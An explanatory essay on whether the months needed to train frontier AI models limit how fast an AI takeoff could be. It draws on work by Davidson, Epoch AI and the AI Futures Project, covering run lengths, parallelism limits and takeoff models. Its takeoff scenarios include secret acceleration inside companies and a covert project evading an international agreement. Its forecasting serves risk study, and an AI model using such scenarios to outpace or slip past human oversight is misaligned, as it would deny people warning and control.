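# Does the time needed to train AI models limit how fast takeoff can be?

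## The question and why training time matters to it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding humans. Forecasters disagree widely about how long it would last, and much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that the leading AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI research were fully automated, meaning that AI systems could do all the work of improving AI without human researchers, each better system could help make the next one, perhaps faster each time.

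Training a leading AI model takes months of computation on a large cluster of chips. Tom Davidson put the figure at about three months in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note published by Forethought. An AI researcher might think of a better algorithm in an afternoon, but the model that uses it may still need three months of training. This raises the question of whether takeoff can happen in less than a year, or even in less than three months.

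The question matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. Such an explosion would avoid the most obvious speed limit, the time needed to design and manufacture new chips, but it would still require training. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treat training time as one of two major obstacles to such an explosion. The other is the limited number of experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run.

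### How a model comes to exist

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting them on a cluster of chips. In pretraining, the first and traditionally longest stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of data. In an example from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a network early in training completes "Pleased to meet" with "you", and after training on roughly an internet's worth of text it has absorbed a vast amount of knowledge, because knowledge helps with prediction.

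Post-training is any later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson could still describe pretraining as taking several months and fine-tuning as far shorter, though they noted that the later stage was becoming longer and more important.

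Retraining means training a new model from scratch so that it benefits from better algorithms. Some improvements don't need it. For example, developers can improve the scaffolding (the software around a model, such as its tools, memory and prompts) without changing the model's parameters. But a new network structure, or a better way of learning from the original data, generally helps only models trained with it.

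To compare runs that use different algorithms, forecasters use effective compute. The raw unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Davidson's earlier takeoff report for Open Philanthropy defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, so that one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A software doubling is an improvement that halves the compute needed to reach a given capability. Written out for a single run:

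effective compute = FLOP per day × days of training × software efficiency

With the chips fixed, FLOP per day is roughly fixed too. Developers can then use a gain in efficiency to train a more capable model in the same number of days or an equally capable model in fewer, or they can divide the gain between the two. Eth and Davidson imagine two-month runs and a 30-fold efficiency gain. Developers could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about twenty days and the remaining factor of ten to increase capability.

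### The improvement loop

In the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion, AI systems doing AI research look for better algorithms. Developers, or the AI systems themselves, then use what they find to train a new model. After post-training and testing, copies of the new model take over the research.

Like the second stage, the first involves training. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* points out that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, so researchers try them, and each experiment consists of training a new model and checking whether the change helped. Most of these models are small. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month at a leading company, in which one big ongoing training run takes most of the compute and the rest goes to teams that each do about one small run a week. Ideas that survive the small tests move up to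 larger ones and eventually into the big run.

Research continues during a three-month training run, but at the old generation's pace, because the researchers are still copies of the old model. The run delays the feedback from better models to faster research. If the researchers find something in the second week that nobody can add to the current run, it has to wait for the next one.

The delay also matters more as research gets faster. Suppose a company takes nine months to develop better algorithms and then three months to train a model with them, one after the other. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from twelve months to 3.9, which is only about three times faster. Even if research became instantaneous, the cycle would still take three months. This pattern is called Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up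 more of the total time. Toner and colleagues apply the law to research tasks that AI cannot automate, and the arithmetic is the same for a training run that AI cannot shorten.

"Cannot shorten" is carrying a lot of weight there. Whether it is true decides which of several quite different objections one is making.

### Blocking, slowing and setting a minimum

People who say that training takes too long for a fast takeoff may mean that training time stops progress from accelerating, that it makes progress accelerate more slowly, or that it sets a minimum takeoff time however good the AI researchers are. These claims are easy to confuse, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

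A fast takeoff usually requires AI progress to accelerate, meaning that each doubling of capabilities takes less time than the last (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). In a hypothetical case, equal steps in capability would take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, if training were instantaneous. Training time could either multiply the length of every step or add a fixed delay to it.

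| Months taken | Instant training | Training doubles every step | Training adds 3 months to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 12 | 24 | 15 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Step 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| First four steps | 22.5 | 45 | 34.5 |
| Any number of steps | under 24 | under 48 | no upper limit |

If each step of AI progress takes less time than the one before, doubling the length of every step slows progress but doesn't stop it from accelerating. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes this argument about a shortage of good training data, on the condition that the shortage slows every stage by the same factor. The argument applies to training time only if training runs get shorter along with everything else. If each run always takes three months, the steps still get shorter but never drop below three months, so the rate of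 progress levels off at one step per quarter.

But the first four steps finish more than ten months sooner with the fixed delay than with the doubling. A takeoff in which every step has a minimum duration can therefore be faster than one that training slows without setting a minimum. Which is faster depends on the number of steps.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. It shows that capability can head for a vertical asymptote (infinite capability at a finite date) only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. This cannot happen with a fixed generation time, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. According to the paper, any period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer cut the generation time.

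This is a strong result, but it doesn't set a minimum takeoff time. The paper's author doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become literally infinite, and takeoff ends at a finite level, wherever one puts it. Growth with no vertical asymptote can still reach that level quickly if each generation improves enough on the last.

### From one training run to a whole takeoff

Suppose that no run can take less than three months. If the generations have to follow one another, the time spent on training is at least

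number of new generations needed × shortest possible run

and the first factor matters as much as the second. Say, purely for illustration, that takeoff requires ten software doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold. If each new generation delivers two of them, takeoff needs five runs and at least fifteen months. If each delivers five, two runs and six months will do. One very large jump would need a single run, and part of that run might already be over when the clock starts. If developers could get the whole gain from scaffolding and brief post-training, full training runs would set no minimum at all.

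The gain per generation depends partly on how much the researchers discover before the next run begins. A company can save up several improvements for one run and make a bigger jump, but the old model then has to do the research for longer. There may also be a limit on how much more intelligent than itself a system each generation can create. Eth and Davidson's pessimistic case requires both this limit and lengthy training for each new system. Without the limit, a long training run would be a single delay rather than one that recurs with each generation.

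Run lengths need not stay fixed either. Let the first run last *t* months and each later run take a fraction *k* of the time of the one before. However many runs there are, their total length stays below

*t* + *tk* + *tk*² + … = *t* / (1 − *k*)

Eth and Davidson calculate how long a series of progressively shorter training runs would take if the first lasted two months. If each run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into 8 months. If the first run takes three months, an unlimited series takes less than a year only if each run is less than three-quarters as long as the one before. These totals don't include time for research between runs.

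They acknowledge that efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make models smarter, so the feedback loop strengthens more slowly. Research may not produce enough gains for both, and shortening the runs would then stop the acceleration it was meant to protect.

The number of generations also depends on where takeoff starts and ends. Kokotajlo and Lifland start it at a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes the best human programmers in AI research but typically still leaves humans to choose the experiments. They end it at an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A takeoff that starts at full automation covers a smaller gain in ability and may need fewer training runs.

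### The main positions, and what depends on them

In the Forethought note on retraining, Davidson argues that the need to retrain would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. The AI Futures Project has moved towards giving training more weight. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that improved algorithms "can be almost immediately applied to train better AIs". That is a fair contrast with new chips, but it overlooks how long the training itself takes. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that its model left out retraining time during takeoff until recently. The model now simulates the training run explicitly.

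Sceptics tend to see training as one slow step among many. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their job to produce training data. Reed suspects that developers would first need months of recordings, that the first round wouldn't work, and that learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. Reed thinks delays like these could lengthen takeoff by several years. On this view, shorter training runs would help, but the other steps would still have to happen in order.

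Training time can hold takeoff back only if automated research would otherwise speed up, which is in doubt. Some of the experts whom Toner and colleagues brought together expect AI progress to level off early even if AI does more and more of the research.

If they are wrong, the length of takeoff largely determines how much warning anyone gets. Toner and colleagues worry that faster progress would leave researchers, executives and policymakers less time to notice dangerous capabilities, understand them and intervene. They also worry that much of the acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says the period when the most extreme risks emerge is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". A takeoff that requires several long training runs gives safety researchers months to study one generation before the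 next arrives, while one that needs only a single run, or none, may not.

Extra months also have a potential drawback. If long runs lead companies to save up improvements, each new model will be a bigger improvement on the last, and Forethought warned in a 2026 paper that large jumps between releases take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Governments might also be able to lengthen the runs by restricting access to chips, since the same run takes longer on fewer of them. The AI Futures Project says that simulating training explicitly lets it estimate how policies that restrict compute for AI development would affect the pace of progress.

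## What sets the length of a training run

A training run lasts as long as the chips need to get through the arithmetic:

duration = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into training the model. It never reaches 100%, largely because chips spend time waiting for data. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) the model is trained on.

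Meta published the numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pretraining took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that size each chip managed about 400 trillion FLOP per second, or 41% of its peak. So:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days

Hardware kept breaking during the run, and Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day stretch, about one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the run took at most 75 days if all the chips were used throughout.

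Bigger training runs need not take much longer. Meta trained an earlier model, LLaMA 65B, on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 21 days with 2,048 older A100 chips, according to figures in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 70 times as much arithmetic but only about three times as long, because Meta used eight times as many chips and each did 2.7 times as much work per second.

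Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 A100s. Evidence from 2026 is thinner. In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) reports outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, and infers a gap of five to six months between two of OpenAI's recent base models. Three months still looks like a fair round figure.

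Companies can partly choose how many chips to use for a training run. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also use compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. If a company normally uses a quarter of its chips for its big run, it could shorten a three-month run to a little over three weeks by using all of them, but its experiments would stop in the meantime.

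Getting more chips usually takes longer than the training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and that building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. The fastest exception it gives is xAI's Colossus, a cluster of over 100,000 H100s built in 122 days.

### Why runs don't last for years

A developer could also get more compute by training for longer, but a three-year run would finish with three-year-old algorithms. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) turns this tradeoff into a formula.

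Suppose a developer has to finish by a deadline *T* and starts at time *S*. Algorithms and hardware together improve at a rate *g*, and the developer is stuck with whatever is available at the start. The effective compute by the deadline is then proportional to

(*T* − *S*) · e^(*gS*)

Starting later makes the first factor smaller and the second larger. To find the best start, set the derivative with respect to *S* to zero:

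e^(*gS*) · [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1] = 0, so *T* − *S* = 1/*g*

The best length for a training run is 1/*g*. In Epoch AI's 2025 update, algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. That makes *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, and 1/*g* about 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At this rate, waiting a month makes each remaining day of training about 12% more productive. A developer with twelve months left loses only 8% of the training time by waiting a month, so the delay increases the total training done. With four months left, the same delay would use up 25% of the time, which outweighs the gain.

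The result depends heavily on what one assumes will improve. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years when they assumed only hardware would improve, and 6.5 months when they assumed algorithms would also improve and budgets would grow. The 2025 update leaves out growing budgets because developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips mid-run, but they have less scope to change the algorithms once training has begun.

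Training runs have been getting closer to the limit. Epoch AI found that training time among 38 leading language models since 2020 grew about 1.4-fold each year (1.3 to 1.5). If that trend continues, training time will reach the calculated optimum around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

None of this sets a minimum length for a training run. The formula gives the length beyond which a developer would do better to start later, but a developer can still choose to train for only a week. The loss from a shorter run isn't very large. A run that lasts *x* times the optimal length gets *x* · e^(1 − *x*) of the maximum effective compute, so a three-month run gets about two-thirds of it. An 18-month run gets about 70%, so the upper limit isn't strict either.

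Developers also might not choose run lengths this way. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a month often brings no better hardware. In a sample of 95 past runs, the chips were on average about two and a half years old, which is older than would be expected if developers were maximising compute per dollar. Chips also keep their value after a run, so a company that buys them for a short run hasn't wasted the money.

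Sevilla and colleagues respond to the general objection that labs don't plan around deadlines by arguing that many labs start runs at different times, and those far from the optimum "will be outclassed". This argument seems right for very long runs, and no run in the sample lasted more than six months. It is much weaker as an explanation of why runs last three months rather than five. Developers probably care at least as much about the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

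During a takeoff, *g* would not stay at 1.40. If, hypothetically, algorithms doubled in efficiency every month while hardware kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, the optimal run length would fall to about 42 days, or 44 if hardware stood still. Faster progress favors shorter runs because a long run would be out of date before it finished. The formula also leaves out any effect the finished model has on the rate of progress. If the model would speed up research, the developer has a further reason to finish early.

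Progress may already be faster than Epoch's inputs assume. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. It is unclear how much of this comes from better algorithms. gw thinks two years of accumulated research reached the models at once, just as OpenAI started scaling up pretraining again. If algorithms were now improving tenfold a year, the optimal training run would last about four and a half months.

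### How short a run could be

Parts of training have to happen in order, so using ten times as many chips does not always make a run ten times shorter, although the duration formula seems to imply that it would.

In each training step, the chips pass a batch of text through the model, calculate how to change each parameter so that the model predicts the text better, and make the changes. Meta planned about 1.2 million of these steps for Llama 3.1 405B, and each took around five seconds. Developers can split the work within a step among more chips, but they have to run the steps in order because each one starts from the parameters produced by the one before.

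They can take fewer, larger steps. A bigger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and more chips can work on it at once. But once the estimate is good enough, making it better hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximation from 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

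A training step makes half the maximum progress when the batch is as large as the noise scale, and 91% when the batch is ten times that size. Using ten times the chips to process the larger batch would therefore make training less than twice as fast. The critical batch size is the point where these diminishing returns set in.

The critical batch size changes during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly in models with one and seven billion parameters and used the results to justify starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. They retrained the smaller model this way and got slightly better results with 43% fewer steps. Meta similarly enlarged Llama's batches from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million. Fewer steps shorten a run only if the developer has spare chips for the larger batches. *How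 to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds that the relation between batch size and the number of steps depends mainly on the amount of data and hardly on the size of the model, so runs with more data can use more chips.

The next problem is moving data. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, and using more chips means cutting the tables into smaller pieces. Halving the sides of two square tables reduces the arithmetic to an eighth, but the data to move only to a quarter. With small enough pieces, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. A developer can still speed up training by buying more chips, if it accepts that they will be idle much of the time.

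Buying chips does nothing about latency, the delay before a multiplication or a message between chips can finish however small it is. A model's layers work in sequence, and so do the steps. If each layer needs four multiplications per step, then

shortest duration = 4 × layers × latency × number of steps

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the latency is nine microseconds. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so at that latency its 1.2 million training steps would take at least an hour and a half. The actual run took more than two months.

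Larger models need more training steps, so the minimum training time rises. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, with the hardware and methods of 2024, a three-month run can use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before utilisation drops substantially, which is about 500 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run is impossible with any number of chips. In their simplified equations, the largest possible run grows with the square of its duration, so one can also calculate the shortest possible duration for a run of a given size.

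| Training compute (FLOP) | Shortest run at good utilisation | Shortest run with unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 4 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 20 days | 15 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 months | 3 days |
| 10³⁰ | 21 months | 20 days |

(Llama's three hours here differ from the hour and a half above because the general estimate assumes smaller batches.)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their compute estimates could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would put the durations off by a factor of three to ten. The estimates depend heavily on how quickly the critical batch size grows. With a more generous published estimate of that growth, the three-month threshold for good utilisation rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They consider this rather optimistic. Latency is the limit least likely to ease on its own. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale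 Model Training* says latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance since 2017.

Their model also assumes that chips never fail. Training Llama 3.1 405B in four days would take about 275,000 H100s. At Meta's rate of interruptions per chip, the run would be interrupted every eleven minutes, and a single failure can force the whole job to restart. The chips don't all have to be in one place, though. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

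Training runs of up to about 10²⁷ FLOP usually take three months, much longer than the hardware requires. Developers mostly lack the chips to go faster. Finishing a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 20 days would take about 1.4 million H100s, while an Epoch researcher quoted by Transformer puts the minimum for a run of that size at 200,000 chips.

### A faster run or a better model

With a fixed stock of chips, as in a software intelligence explosion, developers can make runs much shorter only by using efficiency gains for speed rather than capability. So far they have chosen capability. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, yet the largest runs have still got longer. The AI company Magic recently made the same choice. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading openly available model, with about 50 times less compute. On the same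 chips, a saving of that size would cut a three-month run to less than two days. Magic then used ten times as much compute to train a model that predicts text better than any open base model.

Cutting a training run from three months to eleven days takes an eightfold gain in software efficiency. Those three doublings could have gone into a better model, but the developer gives them up only once. If later runs also last eleven days, every further doubling can go into capability. Shorter training uses up more doublings only if runs keep getting shorter, which is the case that matters for Davidson's argument about retraining.

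Limits on parallel training would eventually also limit how much better algorithms can shorten a run, though not soon. At Llama's utilisation, a 10²⁷ FLOP run on 200,000 H100s takes nearly five months. By the same rough equations as in the table, better algorithms could cut that about 50-fold, to around three days, before the model became too small to keep all those chips busy.

Some algorithms work better in larger runs, so cutting a run's compute can lose part of their benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design is worth a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows evenly between those sizes, a developer who cuts the larger run to a tenth of its compute keeps a factor of about 3. The loss is modest but grows with every further cut, so very short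 runs would lose somewhat more capability than the simple arithmetic implies. Davidson guesses that scale-dependence in general does not significantly slow a software intelligence explosion, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

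## How retraining changes models of takeoff

A takeoff that needs several training runs goes much faster if each run is shorter than the last. Suppose takeoff needs six consecutive runs, the first run lasts 100 days, and research between runs takes no time.

| Days | All runs equal | Each half the last | Each half the last, minimum 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
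| Run 3 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Run 4 | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Run 5 | 100 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Run 6 | 100 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Total | 600 | 197 | 208 |

When each run takes half as long as the one before, the first two take 150 of the 197 days. The ten-day minimum adds only 11 days, because it applies to runs that were already short. It would matter more in a takeoff that needed dozens of runs.

On the same chips, though, making the sixth run 32 times shorter than the first uses up five software doublings.

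### Davidson's two estimates

In the Forethought note on retraining, Davidson starts from a standard economic model of technological progress. Each improvement in software takes more research than the last, but better software also makes the AI researchers more productive. The balance between these effects determines *N*, the number of times software has to double before the pace of progress doubles, so a lower *N* means faster acceleration. Davidson estimates that *N* is roughly five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

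That model leaves out training, so Davidson adds it as a second step after research. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers now have to halve the time each step takes. Five software doublings halve the research time. Developers use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which halves the training time. *N* therefore rises from five to six.

This lengthens takeoff by about 20%. If software at first doubles every *d* months, then after *n* doublings the next one takes about *d* × 2^(−*n*/*N*) months. An unlimited number of doublings takes about

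*N* × *d* ÷ ln 2 months

If *d* is one month, takeoff takes 7.2 months for *N* = 5 and 8.7 months for *N* = 6. Retraining causes the largest proportional delay when takeoff would otherwise be fastest. In a very aggressive case with *N* = 1, retraining raises *N* to 2, so takeoff takes twice as long.

The length of a training run doesn't appear in this calculation, because Davidson assumes that runs shrink in step with research, whatever length they start from. The calculation also assumes that research and training happen one after the other, although in practice research continues during a run. It further assumes that halving a run's compute halves its duration, which stops being true near the limits on parallel training. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rough equations, the minimum duration of a run falls only with the square root of its compute. A developer at that limit would need two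 software doublings to halve a run's duration, so *N* would rise from five to seven.

Davidson's second estimate comes from a spreadsheet. A company has just trained an AI that fully automates AI research, using 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. From then on, half of that compute goes to research and half to training the AI further. The AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to all the effective training compute it has received so far. For *N* = 3, the rules amount to

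- daily growth in *E* = *S* ÷ 200
- daily growth in *R* = *E* ÷ 60
- *S* = *R*^1.5

where *E* is accumulated effective training compute, *R* is accumulated research and *S* is software efficiency. All three start at 1. The 200 is there because half the cluster would need 200 days to repeat the original run with the original algorithms. At the AI's starting productivity, it would take 60 days to double the accumulated research.

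Growth is slow at first because a few weeks of extra training add little to a 100-day run. Effective training compute reaches 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (The text of Davidson's note gives 100-fold for day 200, but its table and the equations above both give about 13-fold.) For comparison, Davidson runs a second spreadsheet in which better algorithms make the AI more productive immediately.

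| *N* | First software doubling (months) | Takeoff without retraining (months) | With a 100-day initial run | With a 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The bottom row is faster for two reasons, since it combines a low *N* with a much quicker first doubling.

These durations measure the time until capability becomes infinite, which happens in the equations because they have no upper limit on software. A real takeoff would end sooner. In the equations' middle case with a 100-day initial run, effective training compute grows a thousandfold in a little under a year, about three-quarters of the time it takes capability to become infinite.

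With a 100-day initial run, retraining makes takeoff more than three times as long in the spreadsheet, compared with 20% longer in the first estimate. Davidson attributes the difference to the spreadsheet's starting point, when software is already improving about ten times faster than in early 2025 but the latest training run still took 100 days. If runs had shortened as research sped up, they would take about ten days by then. The spreadsheet fits a world in which full automation arrives suddenly, while the first estimate fits one in which AI takes over research gradually and companies shorten their runs along the way.

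The spreadsheet's starting point looks closer to what companies have done so far, since the largest runs have become longer even as AI has taken over more of the research. Companies might switch to shorter runs once long ones clearly hold them back. They would have a strong reason to, because with *N* = 4.3, cutting the initial run by 70 days brings the end of takeoff forward by eleven months. A long initial run leaves a large stock of past training that new training has to outgrow, so the AI researchers improve slowly in the early months, which delays all the progress that follows.

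Davidson concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand, or gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently turn out to be large. The spreadsheet includes neither kind of gain. Ten months is also not a minimum takeoff time, because it depends on guesses about *N* and the first doubling, and the bottom row of the table gives a time well under ten months.

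The spreadsheet doesn't really retrain anything from scratch, despite the note's title. The AI keeps the benefit of all its old training, and better algorithms apply only to the compute added later. A new model would start from nothing, but the better algorithms would apply to all of its training. With algorithms ten times as efficient and half the cluster, it would need 20 days to catch up with the original 100-day run, and the company would have no better researcher in the meantime. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version with retraining from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

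### From AI 2027 to an explicit training run

Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy used the same kind of economic model to simulate how long the effective compute of the largest training run would take to grow 10,000-fold. That was Davidson's best guess for the gap between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The median was three years. That period begins well before AI research is fully automated, so it isn't directly comparable with the spreadsheet's estimate of months.

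For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland divided takeoff into three gaps and guessed how long human researchers would need to cross each one without additional training compute. Then they simulated how much faster the work would go with AI.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of AI research | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5× | 4 years |
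| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25× | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250× | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000× | – |

(They also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one.)

In the forecast, 118 years' worth of human research happens in thirteen months. At a 250-fold speed-up, 68 years' worth would happen during a single 100-day training run. For the speed-up to keep rising, the AIs doing the research would have to improve well before such a run could finish. The forecast allows for this by assuming that companies can use new algorithms almost immediately, and in the accompanying story the company trains its models continuously.

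The median forecast of thirteen months leaves enough time for four three-month training runs in a row, so it could still hold if each run brought a large enough gain. The fast end of the forecast is harder to defend. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence by June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder, which leaves time for one such run at most.

The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 still had no delay for retraining. The AIs' research abilities rose directly with effective compute, so when the simulated researchers found a better algorithm, they immediately became better at research.

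The new model's median takeoff was slower than the April forecast's, for reasons unrelated to training. Much of the change came from a new way of estimating research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In April's median case, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new median case, it took 1.2 times as long, counting only improvements in taste after full automation. Each doubling was still faster than the last in 38% of simulations. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff, to superintelligence in under a year. Lifland's own estimate was 30%.

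A training delay would slow some of these simulations much more than others. A three-month training run takes up a shrinking share of each doubling if doublings get longer. But if each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the seventh takes only about an eighth as long as the first before adding training time, so training soon takes up most of the time.

The AI Futures Project found roughly this pattern in 2026, when it began to simulate the leading model's training run. Better algorithms now improve the simulated AI only after they have been used in training, which the group says makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Overall, takeoff became "somewhat slower", though the update shows the size of the change only in charts. In the same update, Lifland raised two estimates of research taste, which makes takeoff faster, so comparing headline forecasts from before and after would understate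 the effect of training.

The median time from automated coder to superintelligence may not have changed much. Before the update, Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that it was about two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than ten. Two years is enough for eight three-month training runs, and at that pace training would be one of several delays.

The group built the new simulation for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The length of training runs matters much more in that scenario. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimates that a secret project breaking the agreement would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before it. A run that would have taken those labs 100 days would take the project more than eight years, unless it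 found better algorithms. The team estimates a chance of around 10% that such a project would, without being detected, build AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2040.

### Experiments take time too

Even if training a new generation took no time, researchers would still have to train small models to test their ideas. Sceptics of *AI 2027* usually apply Amdahl's law here. If 1% of the research process cannot go faster, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 100-fold. The April forecast depended on speed-ups of 250-fold and eventually 2,000-fold.

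Kokotajlo and Lifland had already applied this reasoning to coding. They assumed that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times faster, but estimated only a fivefold overall speed-up, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next. The same problem arises at the later milestones. In their sketch of a typical month, each research team does about one small training run a week. At a 250-fold speed-up, the company would have to make nearly five years' worth of human progress each week.

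It could do so by running smaller and shorter experiments, or by learning more from each one. The AI Futures Project's model relies mainly on the second. In it, faster coding helps less and less as the company runs short of compute for experiments, and the fastest takeoffs come from better research taste. Lifland estimates that the best human researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and an AI might do much better than them. The AIs could also move into areas of research that need less compute.

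This is a good reply for experiments. Amdahl's law limits how fast researchers can get through a given list of steps, and better taste shortens the list. Better taste helps less with the big training runs. Researchers with excellent taste may waste fewer runs and get a larger gain from each, but they still have to wait for a run to end before they have the new model.

Estimates of how far AI research taste will surpass human taste are mostly guesswork. Lifland told Filan that the rate at which AIs improve at it "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks whose answers can be checked. This is evidence that AI can match human taste, but a 250-fold speed-up would require AI taste to be far better than that.

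There may be other slow steps that nobody has modeled. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author allows for them by giving each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum. This minimum applies only to the period between an automated coder and an AI that matches the top human experts, so superintelligence would come later still. It is a judgment about unknown delays, not an estimate of training time.

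## What can improve without a full new training run

Davidson concludes that takeoff would probably take at least ten months, but this leaves out gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently. If those gains are large, AI researchers could keep improving while the next model trains, or delay training it.

In the 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and three co-authors tried to measure such gains. They estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement on a benchmark. Most of the techniques they reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than a twentyfold one, or roughly two to four software doublings. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For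 a three-month training run, 1% is about 22 hours on the same chips.

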